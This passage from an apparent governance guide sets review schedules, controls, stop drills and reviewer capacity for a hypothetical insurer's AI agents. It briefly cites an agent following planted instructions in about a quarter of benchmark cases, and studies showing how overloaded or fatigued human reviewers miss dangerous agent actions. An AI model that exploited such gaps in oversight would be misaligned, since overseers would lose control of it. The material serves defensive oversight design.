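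An expiry date on longer-lasting permissions means someone has to justify keeping them. The owner should see which tools the agent has used since the last renewal, because access to an unused tool is easy to remove. A reminder a week before expiry would prevent the refund agent from stopping because its owner was on holiday.

The Five Eyes guide recommends expanding agents' access and autonomy in stages, and reducing them after failures. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, took this approach with coding agents in October 2025. According to IMDA, GovTech first limited the agents to its own employees and to lower-risk systems, without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile, it built central logging and tested the controls for the next phase, which makes the agents available to other government agencies and then to contractors.

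### Adversarial tests and stop drills

In an adversarial test, or red teaming, staff or outside specialists try to make the agent break its rules so that the deployer can fix the weakness. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an agent based on GPT-4 followed planted instructions about a quarter of the time. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this figure is weak evidence about current models. Deployers need to repeat such tests because the results go out of date.

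Tests can also check access rights. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company in IMDA's case studies, had a consultancy test whether its internal agent revealed data to employees who weren't authorised to see it. The testers used seven accounts across four business areas and compared the answers given to users with and without access. The insurer could run the same kind of test with claims handlers who should see only certain customers' medical details.

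A stop drill tests whether the deployer can shut an agent down and manage without it. At its normal pace, the refund agent would send about 21 more payments during a 15-minute shutdown. During the drill, someone should time the shutdown, confirm that no payments leave afterwards, and have staff process refunds by hand for an hour. If each refund takes two minutes, three people could keep up with the agent's normal volume. The drill also gives staff practice in work the agent normally does.

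Restoring an earlier version of the agent may not be enough. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state would have been sufficient in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. They also cite research showing that a restored agent can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. The drill should therefore include checking which payments have gone through before anyone restarts the agent.

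### Controls for the insurer's four systems

The frequencies below are judgements based on each system's tier and the harm it could do. The insurer should adjust them as it learns which controls find faults.

| Control | Scheduling agent (low) | Claims assistant (medium) | Refund agent (high) | Infrastructure agent (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Tool calls | Tool calls, drafts and handlers' corrections | Plans, tool calls and every payment | Plans, every command and its result |
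| Alerts | Daily summary of unusual changes | Immediate, if it tries to open another customer's file | Within a minute, for duplicate or unusual payments | Immediate, for any refused command |
| Anomaly detection | None | Weekly, after each update | Hourly | Continuous |
| Watching agent | None | Reads a weekly sample of drafts | Reads a daily sample of conversations | Reads every database change before it runs |
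| Human checkpoint | None | Every action | Refunds above the set amount | Deletions and overwrites |
| Limits | 50 meeting changes an hour | One open claim at a time | Hourly total and limit per customer | One database change at a time |
| Renewal of access | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | For each task |
| Adversarial test | Yearly | Every six months | Quarterly | Quarterly |
| Stop drill | Yearly | Every six months | Quarterly | Quarterly, with a test of the backups |

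The refund agent's faults are more likely to appear as a pattern across many payments, so its controls depend more on counting than the infrastructure agent's do.

### One alert on the refund agent

Suppose the insurer's payment provider slows down and one in ten refund requests times out. The agent retries each one, even though the first payment went through.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The provider slows down |
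| 09:07 | The agent pays one customer twice |
| 09:22 | It makes its third duplicate payment; software pauses it and calls the duty reviewer |
| 09:27 | The reviewer responds; after ten minutes without an answer, the call would have gone to a deputy |
| 09:40 | The reviewer compares the agent's log with the bank's record and finds that each duplicate followed a time-out |
| 09:55 | The reviewer confirms that no other agent uses the same payment tool |
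| 10:00 | The head of customer payments keeps the agent paused, assigns three people to process refunds, and asks an engineer to make the tool refuse a second payment for the same refund |
| 13:00 | The corrected tool passes a test with 200 past refunds and 20 simulated time-outs |
| 13:30 | After the engineer has marked the refunds already paid, the head of customer payments restarts the agent on a quarter of the refunds |

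The detection delay is 22 minutes, and the decision follows 38 minutes later. The insurer has made three duplicate payments, worth about £100. Without the alert, it would have made about 200 a day, worth £6,600, for as long as the provider remained slow.

The threshold of three is a compromise. With an average of four legitimate second payments a day, it would raise a false alarm about once every two months. A threshold of two would have paused the agent seven minutes earlier and saved £33, but would raise one about every three days.

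## How many reviewers a faster cadence needs

A faster cadence gives reviewers more to read. If the deployer neither adds reviewers nor chooses more carefully what to send them, cases queue up, and reviewers spend less time on each one and start approving out of habit. The deployer may then catch fewer faults even though it holds more reviews.

### The refund agent's load

Approving every refund at two minutes each would take 67 hours a day. A reviewer has perhaps six hours a day for this work after breaks, meetings and questions from colleagues.

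| Share of refunds sent to people | Refunds a day | Hours a day | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 67 | 12 |
| 25% | 500 | 16.7 | 3 |
| 5% | 100 | 3.3 | 1 |

The agent also works at weekends, so approving everything would take 16 people on five-day weeks, before anyone went on holiday. (The nine people in the fallback plan for a retiring model would have to check refunds for seven and a half hours a day, which they might manage for a few weeks.)

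If people review only 5% of refunds, the number of errors they can catch depends on which refunds they see. A random 5% would contain three or four of the agent's 73 wrong refunds a year. Suppose software instead chose the 5% by looking for warning signs, such as new bank details, and these refunds included 60% of the errors. Reviewers would then have a chance to catch about 44. They should still read some random refunds to find errors without warning signs.

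### When cases arrive faster than people can review them

Twelve reviewers can handle 2,160 refunds a day. If two fall ill, the other ten can handle only 1,800 of the 2,000 that arrive each day, so the backlog grows by 200 a day. After five days, 1,000 refunds are waiting. When the two return, the team can clear only 160 extra refunds a day, so it needs more than six days to catch up. If they stayed away for a month, the backlog would reach 6,000 and a new refund would wait over three days.

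Queues also form below full capacity, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who check AI output. For a single reviewer and cases that arrive at random:

average wait = load/(1 − load) × (1 + v)/2 × average review time

Load is the share of the reviewer's time that incoming cases take up. The quantity v measures how much review times vary: it is their variance divided by the square of their average. With two-minute reviews and v = 1, the waits are:

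| Load | Refunds an hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 24 | 8 minutes |
| 90% | 27 | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 28.5 | 38 minutes |
| 100% or more | 30 or more | Grows without limit |

Variation in review times matters as much as the average. If every review took exactly two minutes, the wait at 80% load would be 4 minutes. If 19 reviews in 20 took one minute and the other took 21, the average review would still take two minutes, but the wait would be 23.

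A long queue also changes how people review. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at each draft and checks it closely only if the chance of an error is above a threshold:

threshold = cost of the reviewer's time ÷ (effectiveness of review × cost of a missed error)

When the queue is long, each minute of checking delays more cases, so a draft needs a higher chance of error to be worth checking. In one example, a larger share of risky drafts raised this threshold from 11% to 33%, so reviewers would no longer check a draft with a 25% chance of an error. The reviewers in this model are rational and never tire, so training them to concentrate would not prevent these skipped checks.

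Hurried checks can lengthen the queue. Suppose a claims handler spends 12 minutes checking each of the claims assistant's recommendations, 5% still contain an error after the check, and each error takes three hours to correct. The average recommendation takes 12 + 0.05 × 180 = 21 minutes of staff time. If the handler halves the checking time and misses twice as many errors, the average rises to 6 + 0.10 × 180 = 24 minutes.

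### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that occurs when people receive many alerts or requests, most of them harmless. A lighter load helps with alert fatigue, which grows with volume, but automation bias can affect even the first case of the day.

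*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review article, describes an experiment on automation bias in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below its baseline. The same article reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check, and that explanations do not reliably help.

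The insurer can reduce this bias by having reviewers work out a refund before they see the agent's figure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors from its output alone, so reviewers also need to see the order and the bank's record.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of fatigue. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent, which asked for permission before it acted. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the automated check that it compared with these testers. None of the testers had their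 own code at stake, but that was true throughout, so it does not easily explain the decline.

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51% of those cells. A majority vote of seven students did slightly worse, because voting adds errors when most voters are wrong. Wrong refunds are a thousand times rarer than the cancerous cells in that experiment. A reviewer who reads 100 random refunds a day would see a wrong one about every 100 days, and would be right to approve everything on the other days.

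Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 50 cases and then gets steadily worse. When the reviewer saw 72% of 125 proposed actions, 22% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw all 125. This result follows from the assumed decline, so the simulation shows how more review could weaken oversight but not at what volume this happens.

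### Evidence from working teams

Controlled studies of oversight across the field mostly use artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes. Records from people at work are messier but closer to the conditions a deployer faces.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let its coding agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

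Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures do not show whether these users catch more mistakes. Someone who no longer approves each step can object only by interrupting. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also asked for approval by default, so part of the shift may be users changing a setting they disliked.

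*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. Ten months later, each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many as before. The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

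| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Because the number of changes tripled, people commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month and approved about twice as many changes without comment as before.

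The share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise. Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary, or the harm may not have appeared yet. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The firm's generous budgets and many new projects also made it an unusually favourable place for AI.

Review rates are lowest among people who run many agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes made without AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, though this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For operators of fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Agents do not explain all of that difference, because these operators' review rate was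 already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use.

### Measuring whether reviewers can keep up

A deployer can detect overload before a serious fault gets through. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend setting a separate limit for each risk tier, based on how much work one reviewer can sustain in a given period. The insurer might set this limit at 144 refunds a day, or 80% of full capacity. It might allow only ten of the infrastructure agent's database plans, even if an engineer had time for more, because a missed error in one could be disastrous.

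Reid and colleagues also list measures to track. None is easy to interpret by itself:

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Queue age: how long the oldest case has waited | It rises from one week to the next | A brief surge, such as claims after a storm |
| Time spent per item | Reviewers approve two-minute cases in ten seconds | Simple cases or a better display |
| Override rate: the share of the agent's decisions that reviewers reject or change | It drops towards zero as the load rises | The agent has improved |
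| Planted errors caught | The share falls, especially late in a shift | The latest planted errors were harder |

The measures are more useful together. If the queue gets shorter while time per item halves, reviewers may have stopped reading. If overrides fall but reviewers still catch the planted errors, the agent has probably improved.

A shorter time per item doesn't show that review has improved, even if reviewers are also more confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies, each with 12 participants, on how people check an agent's work. A redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

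Planting errors is the most direct way to test reviewers, and the share they catch also gives the detection rate for the interval formula. The insurer could add one wrong refund each working day, copied from a real past mistake, and have software block the payment whatever the reviewer decides. That makes about 20 a month, which take 40 minutes in total to read. If reviewers catch 18 of the 20, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so the insurer should combine several months of results before it compares individuals. Staff should know that the insurer plants errors, but not which ones.

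To tell whether reviewers miss errors because of overload or lack of skill, Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what reviewers catch at their normal load with what people catch in a careful check with enough time. If people catch 19 of 20 errors in the careful check and busy reviewers catch 12, more training is unlikely to close the gap.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on an app for labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and people got immediate feedback on these. Of the remaining images, 20% showed a cancerous cell. When the researchers raised the share of known images showing a cancerous cell from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the remaining images but raised more false alarms. The insurer should therefore count the correct refunds that reviewers reject as well as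 the wrong ones they catch.

### When capacity runs out

Reid and colleagues write that once the load exceeds the limit, the deployer can slow the agents, pause some of them, or add reviewers. If the deployer does none of these, reviewers have to spend less time on each case.

Slowing an agent takes effect immediately. The refund agent could stop proposing payments that need approval whenever 60 are waiting, which is two hours' work for one reviewer. Customers would wait longer, but nobody would approve a payment unread. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, similarly lists refusing actions by default as an option when a review team is overloaded. Refusing by default would be wrong for urgent security fixes by the infrastructure agent, so the insurer needs an engineer on call to review them.

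Pausing an agent helps only if the same reviewers check its work. The scheduling agent is the insurer's least important system, but nobody approves its actions, so pausing it would free no reviewer time. The insurer could instead pause the refund agent's work on complicated cases and let it keep handling simple ones.

Adding people takes longest. Experienced reviewers have to train the new ones, so capacity may fall at first. Hiring makes sense if the overload has lasted for some weeks and the work will continue, but it cannot keep pace indefinitely with an agent whose volume keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that when institutions receive more and more AI-written submissions, a team of fixed size can avoid an endless backlog only by accepting a shrinking share of them. If the refund agent grew to 8,000 refunds a day, a person who read 100 a day would see 1.25% of them instead of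 5%.

### Automated review or less autonomy

A deployer that cannot find enough reviewers can have software do more of the checking, or let the agent do less.

In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and that rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. The human testers caught only six of the 116 commands it let through. If both had checked every command, together they would have stopped 89.6%, so tired people add almost nothing as a second layer of review.

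But automated review can block harmless actions. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reports that its automated check blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that about 7% of conversations using the check are interrupted at least once.

Automated review also needs time and access to evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on short financial briefs about three companies, some with planted errors. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to fetch every figure it needed. A deployer that buys automated review should therefore ask which records the reviewer consults for each decision.

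Giving an agent less autonomy can make reviewers' overload worse if it means more approvals. The deployer has to reduce what the agent can do or group many small approvals into a few larger ones. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent reject 3% of requests to take a single action but 39% of the plans it presents. Some of those rejections may reflect taste rather than errors, but people evidently give plans more thought. The infrastructure agent could submit one plan for each maintenance job instead of 40 separate commands, as long as software blocked any command outside the approved plan.

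Suppose the insurer let the refund agent repay only the original card, only once per order, and no more than the customer paid. These rules would prevent many wrong payments without any reviewer. If 10% of refunds fell outside them and staff spent six minutes on each, reviews would take 20 hours a day, or four people. That is a third of the staff needed to approve everything, but still a significant expense. Reid and colleagues warn that tight limits on what agents may do confine them to narrow, procedural tasks.

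The choice depends on how much harm a single miss would do. Automated review suits refunds, because the insurer can compare each one with an order and can tolerate an occasional mistake. If the infrastructure agent proposed one dangerous change a month, automated review with an 11% miss rate would let one through about every nine months. The insurer should therefore remove the agent's permission to overwrite records in bulk and leave such changes to engineers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

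With these limits in place, the insurer's daily review work might look like this, with each reviewer busy for 80% of a six-hour day:

| System | Work for people | Hours a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling agent | None | 0 | 0 |
| Refund agent | 100 refunds at 2 minutes | 3.3 | 1 |
| Claims assistant | 80 recommendations at 12 minutes | 16 | 4 |
| Infrastructure agent | 6 plans at 15 minutes | 1.5 | Part of one engineer's day |

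The table leaves out the staff who handle refunds outside the agent's rules. The insurer can't pool its reviewers, because a claims handler cannot judge a database change, so each group needs a trained deputy. Most of the review work comes from the claims assistant, although it is only in the medium tier. If a third of that review time goes on routine requests for documents, letting the assistant send them without approval would free about five hours a day. It would also move the assistant into the high tier, where extra reviews would offset some of that time.

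## Building the calendar and checking that it works

The insurer has intervals, triggers and controls for each of its four systems, but its staff need a single calendar. It should show when they meet, what they may decide, and which problems go to their managers or the board.

### Workable intervals

The insurer can round the calculated intervals to convenient dates:

| System | Calculated interval | Interval on the calendar | Hours per review |
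|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling agent | 8.9 months | A year | 20 |
| Refund agent | 25 days to 1.4 months | A month | 50 |
| Claims assistant | 7 weeks | Two months | 80 |
| Infrastructure agent | 27 days, without bulk overwrites | A month | 50 |

The hours assume that staff time costs £100 an hour, so a £5,000 review takes 50 hours.

The range for the refund agent depends on whether reviewers find half the faults or all of them. The seven-week figure for the claims assistant assumes that handlers catch three-quarters of its mistakes. Each weekly update adds one point to the insurer's count of changes, and two months contain at most nine updates. If every review includes a full reassessment, the count normally returns to zero before it reaches ten.

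The calendar assumes that the insurer has withdrawn the infrastructure agent's permission to overwrite records in bulk, because with that permission the agent would need weekly reviews, which would take 2,600 hours a year. If this cuts the monthly chance of a £20 million accident from one in 40 to one in 400, the expected harm from an undetected fault falls to £50,000 a month, and the best interval between reviews rises to 27 days. Twelve reviews a year take 600 hours, which is 2,000 fewer than weekly reviews would take.

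### Who meets and what they may decide

| Rhythm | Who takes part | What they receive | What they may decide | What goes to the next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, 30 minutes | Duty reviewer, without a meeting | Alerts, age of the queue, results of the nightly test | Pause an agent, lower a limit, return to the previous version | Any pause; any case that has waited over a day |
| Weekly, 45 minutes | Owners of the four systems, an engineer, a member of the risk team | The week's alerts and rejected actions, a blind check of 50 refunds, tests of the claims assistant's new version | Accept or block a release, tighten an alert, start a triggered review | Faults that affected customers; requests for wider permissions |
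| Monthly, 90 minutes | Head of risk (chair), compliance officer, owners of the three riskier systems; internal audit observes | Review reports, overdue work, the count of changes | Change a tier, interval, limit or permission; suspend a system | Serious incidents; risks above the level the board accepts |
| Quarterly, one hour | Board | A report of about four pages | Set the level of risk, allow or forbid a type of use, fund more reviewers | Nothing; instructions go back to the committee |
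| Yearly | Internal audit, then the board's audit committee | The year's records and any evidence the auditors request | Require changes to the calendar itself | The audit report, to the full board |

Staff at the lower levels can restrict an agent immediately, but only the committee or the board can give it more freedom, because a needless pause usually does far less harm than a limit raised by mistake. Owners explain their systems to the committee but do not vote on them.

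### The insurer's year

In 2027, the insurer reviews the refund agent in the first week of each month and the infrastructure agent in the third. The rest of the year looks like this:

| Month | Other reviews | Adversarial tests and stop drills | Board and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Claims assistant | | |
| February | | Refund agent | |
| March | Claims assistant | Infrastructure agent | Board report |
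| April | | Claims assistant | |
| May | Claims assistant | Refund agent | |
| June | Scheduling agent | Infrastructure and scheduling agents | Board report |
| July | Claims assistant | | |
| August | | Refund agent | |
| September | Claims assistant | Infrastructure agent | Board report; audit begins |
| October | | Claims assistant | Audit continues |
| November | Claims assistant | Refund agent | Audit report, before the directors set the budget |
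| December | | Infrastructure agent | Board report; policy, risk register and training for 2028 |

January and July have no drills, which leaves time for overdue work. The insurer should also enter any dates fixed by law, such as 1 May if it operates in Canada.

A triggered review can replace a scheduled one if it includes the same checks. When the refund agent's supplier announces in January that it will withdraw the model, the comparison of the old and new models covers much of that month's scheduled review. Somebody still has to check the agent's permissions, which the comparison does not cover.

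The calendar takes about 3,450 hours a year:

| Role | Daily and weekly work | Reviews | Tests and drills | Committee, board and audit | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund reviewer and claims handlers | 582 | 180 | 44 | 0 | 806 |
| Engineers | 39 | 396 | 220 | 0 | 655 |
| Owners of the systems | 156 | 152 | 0 | 112 | 420 |
| Risk team and compliance officer | 39 | 972 | 66 | 276 | 1,353 |
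| Internal audit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 174 | 174 |
| Directors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| **All roles** | **816** | **1,700** | **330** | **604** | **3,450** |

That is the work of 2.3 people, at six useful hours a day and 250 days a year. Approving refunds, claims recommendations and database plans takes about another 5,600 hours. Reading 30 claim files a week to check the claims assistant's new version takes up over half of the reviewers' and handlers' daily and weekly work.

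The risk team's share would fill 90% of one person's year. The insurer needs at least two people who can do this work, because the table leaves out triggered reviews and somebody has to cover holidays.

At £100 an hour, the calendar costs £345,000 a year. On the insurer's estimates, the shorter intervals prevent about £1.5 million of harm a year compared with yearly reviews. The calendar would pay for itself even if those estimates were four times too high.

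### One agent and no risk department

A small company can keep the same schedule with far less work. Suppose an online shop with 12 staff uses one agent to answer customers' emails and issue refunds of up to £50. The office manager set it up and runs it.

| Rhythm | Who | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Office manager | Check alerts and the previous day's total refunds | 10 minutes |
| Weekly | Bookkeeper | Compare 20 random refunds with their orders | 40 minutes |
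| Monthly | Director and bookkeeper | Compare refunds with the bank statement, read complaints and supplier notices, decide whether to change the limits | 1 hour each |
| Quarterly | Director and office manager | Switch the agent off for an hour, remove tools it no longer needs | 2 hours each |
| Yearly | Outside accountant, or a manager from another company | Check ten past decisions and whether the staff kept to the calendar | Half a day |

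This takes about 120 hours a year, or a little over two hours a week. If the bookkeeper finds no errors in a quarter's 260 refunds, the error rate is probably below about 1.2%. The bookkeeper and the director should also check the agent on the day its model, tools or permissions change.

The office manager shouldn't be the only person who checks the agent, since people easily overlook mistakes in their own work. If nobody else has time, the director should lower the £50 limit or have the agent draft refunds for a person to send.

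### The FSI Agent Governance calendar

The FSI Agent Governance Framework is free guidance for US financial firms that use Microsoft 365 agents. Its *CSA Quick Reference* describes it as open-source, community-maintained and "NOT a Microsoft product". The version history on its code-hosting page (FSI Agent Governance Framework, 2026) lists every release under one account, "judeper". No regulator endorses the framework, and its *Governance Fundamentals* (2026) states that it is not legal, regulatory or compliance advice.

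The FSI Agent Governance Framework's *Governance Operating Calendar*, dated February 2026, sets out 51 recurring tasks drawn from 71 controls:

| Rhythm | Tasks | Total time | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 9 | 13.5 hours | Search for undeclared agents; read high-risk prompts |
| Monthly | 13 | 24 hours | Audit plug-in permissions; reconcile the inventory |
| Quarterly | 16 | 57 hours | Test for bias; rehearse an incident |
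| Yearly | 13 | 19 to 22 days | Have outsiders validate models; update the policy |

That comes to nearly 1,400 hours a year. Every task has an owner and an expected duration. The checklists require numbers, such as how many high-risk prompts were reviewed, which makes it harder to tick a box without doing the work. The insurer could copy this, along with the monthly check that logs still go back far enough and the quarterly search for agents whose owners have left.

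The tasks name only 30 of the 71 controls. The other 41 come up only in general exercises such as the yearly assessment of every control, which is allotted two days, or about 14 minutes per control. The framework has since grown to 78 controls. The February version of its companion schedule, *Governance Cadence*, lists the 2011 bank guidance, which regulators replaced in April.

About 10 of the calendar's 13.5 weekly hours go on incidents, risky prompts and other records of how agents behave and how people use them. But it allows only four hours a quarter for a risk review of all enterprise agents, however many a firm has, while the insurer spends 50 hours a month on its refund agent alone. The calendar also has no triggers for unscheduled reviews, so a new model could go unnoticed for four weeks until the monthly audit of agent versions, although other parts of the framework call for a fresh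 validation after a material change. A firm could use the calendar to check for forgotten tasks, but should base the hours and intervals on its own agents.

### How often boards discuss AI

Most boards do not discuss AI at every meeting. The consultancy Protiviti and BoardProspects, an online community for directors, surveyed 772 directors and executives. In Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment* (2026), 26% of respondents said AI was on the agenda of every board meeting. In more than 40% of organisations, boards discussed it rarely or only when management raised it. Protiviti notes that some respondents may have left out discussions in committees.

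Deloitte's *Board oversight of AI trends* (2025), a smaller survey of 80 public companies, also found that discussion was irregular. Fifty-six companies answered the question about frequency. Among large companies, 70% put AI on a board or committee agenda as needed, and none put it on the agenda of every regular board meeting. Among mid-sized companies, 13% had it on the agenda of every regular board meeting, but that is only about three companies. The share of companies where neither the board nor a committee had ever discussed AI had fallen by 35 percentage points since 2023.

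Protiviti also found that AI was on every agenda at 63% of organisations that reported high returns from it, compared with 13% of those that reported low returns. Respondents judged the returns themselves, and directors may spend more time on projects that are going well, so the gap does not show that discussing AI improves returns.

Boards are more likely to discuss AI than to have decided what to measure. In the National Association of Corporate Directors' (NACD) *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey*, more than 62% of directors said their boards set aside time for full-board discussions of AI. But in a table from the same survey in NACD's *Governance Surveys*, with 146 respondents, only about 6% had established metrics for management's reports, and about 23% had audited where their company used AI. A board without such metrics or an audit could discuss AI at every meeting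 and still not learn that a particular agent had gone wrong.

### What directors should receive

PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) suggests reporting the share of AI uses that have a risk tier, the share of high-risk systems that pass their tests, the number of significant incidents, and the share of problems fixed on time. PwC sells assurance services, but the measures are sensible. A company with hundreds of systems needs such percentages, but the insurer has only four systems and should report on each by name, because "75% of systems passed" could mean that the infrastructure agent failed.

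The insurer's quarterly report on its agents should contain:

- each system's tier, permissions and limits, with any changes since the last report
- faults and near misses, with the money lost, the customers affected and how each fault came to light
- overdue reviews and changes made without review
- the reviewers' workload and the share of planted errors they caught
- changes that suppliers have announced for the next six months
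- decisions that the committee needs from the board, with its recommendation

Directors should not approve individual releases. In its responsibility table, the FSI Agent Governance Framework's *Operating Model* makes the board responsible for putting enterprise agents into production, but elsewhere it gives final authority to a management committee. The committee is the better choice because a board that meets four times a year would either hold up launches or approve them with little scrutiny.

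Some events cannot wait for the quarterly report. The *Operating Model* has the board hear of a material incident within 48 hours. The insurer should choose 24 hours, because some legal reporting deadlines are only two days. It should also define "material" in advance, since managers under pressure may persuade themselves that an incident is minor. The head of risk could call the chair of the board whenever:

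- losses may exceed £100,000, or a fault affects more than 500 customers
- an agent exposes medical or bank details
- staff cannot stop an agent, or it has acted outside its permissions
- the insurer has to report the incident to an authority

Directors should then make sure that a competent person is in charge, agree on what the insurer will tell customers and regulators, and leave the repair to the engineers.

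### Why the yearly audit remains

The insurer still needs an audit in addition to the calendar's 31 scheduled reviews a year. Reviewers who work with the same owners every month may come to share their assumptions, and they cannot judge their own work impartially. Auditors can repeat one review of each high-tier system from the original records and compare the results.

They can also check whether anyone carried out the committee's decisions. If a quarter of those decisions never took effect, a random check of ten would find at least one such failure about 94% of the time.

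KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026) advises boards that riskier agents need closer and more frequent oversight, and that independent assurance "may be appropriate" in some cases. PwC gives similar advice for the highest-risk systems. Both firms sell independent assurance, but a company's own internal auditors can do much of the work if they report to the audit committee rather than to the managers they examine.

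### Measuring whether the calendar works

Five measures show whether the calendar finds faults and leads to action. Each can mislead by itself:

| Measure | Good sign | How it can mislead | What to check as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | The average is half the review interval or less | It covers only faults that somebody found | The longest delay; planted errors |
| Share of faults found by review rather than by complaint | It rises | Customers may not notice a fault, or may find it hard to complain | Errors in customers' favour |
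| Overdue reviews | None in the high tier | Staff can move the due date or hold an empty review | The original dates; hours spent |
| Changes made without review | The number falls | Staff may have stopped recording changes | Live versions and permissions against the approved ones |
| Decisions taken per meeting | Some meetings change a limit, permission or interval | Trivial decisions raise the count | Whether the decisions took effect |

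If monthly reviews find every fault, the average detection delay should be about 15 days. An average of 46 days would suggest that each review finds only about half of them. But better reviews can also raise the average. Suppose the insurer finds four faults after 5, 10, 15 and 20 days, an average of 12.5. A more thorough review then finds a fifth fault that went unnoticed for 200 days. The average rises to 50 days, but the median rises only from 12.5 to 15, so the insurer should report the median and the longest delay together.

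The share of faults found by review also varies a lot by chance, because the insurer expects only about 13 faults a year across all four systems. If reviewers find six out of eight faults and customers report the other two, the share is 75%, but the long-run share could be from about 35% to 97%. Directors would learn more from reading how each fault was found. The insurer should count faults found by automatic alerts separately, or good monitoring will make the reviews look worse than they are.

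A simple count of overdue reviews gives every delay equal weight. A two-week delay lengthens a monthly interval by almost half but a yearly one by only 4%, so the insurer should report lateness as a share of the interval. It should also separate justified changes made without review from unjustified ones. An engineer who closes a security hole at midnight may be right not to wait for a review, provided somebody reviews the fix within two working days.

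A meeting may end without a decision because there was nothing to fix. The insurer estimates that its four systems together develop 1.1 new faults a month. If faults arrive independently, the chance of no new faults is 33% in a month and about 4% in a quarter. Three monthly meetings in a row without a decision therefore suggest either that the reviews miss faults or that the systems are more reliable than the insurer assumed. If reviewers still catch nearly all the planted errors, greater reliability is the more likely explanation, and the insurer may be able to lengthen some intervals between reviews.

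### How calendars fail

The FSI Agent Governance Framework's *Agentic Center of Excellence* describes several ways oversight of agents can fail. It gives no figures for how common they are, but the mechanisms are easy to recognise.

One way oversight fails is through a "ghost" charter, a signed document that satisfies the auditors but that the company doesn't follow. The charter sets out meetings and reports, but someone cancels the weekly meeting three times in a row, and the monthly scorecard appears only once. The framework recommends logging attendance and decisions so that a missed meeting shows up in the audit records and is escalated to someone more senior.

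The insurer could also make delay inconvenient for the system's owner. If the refund agent's review were two weeks late, software could halve the amount the agent may pay without approval. This would send more refunds to the reviewers, so the owner should get a warning a week before the limit drops.

Reports that lead to no decision waste the time of everyone who prepares and reads them. The framework gives the example of an oversight team that can only make recommendations, which the business is free to ignore. A better report ends with a proposed decision, a person to carry it out and a date. The committee can accept or reject the proposal, or defer it once. If a regular report has led to no decision for a year, the committee should ask whether anyone needs it.

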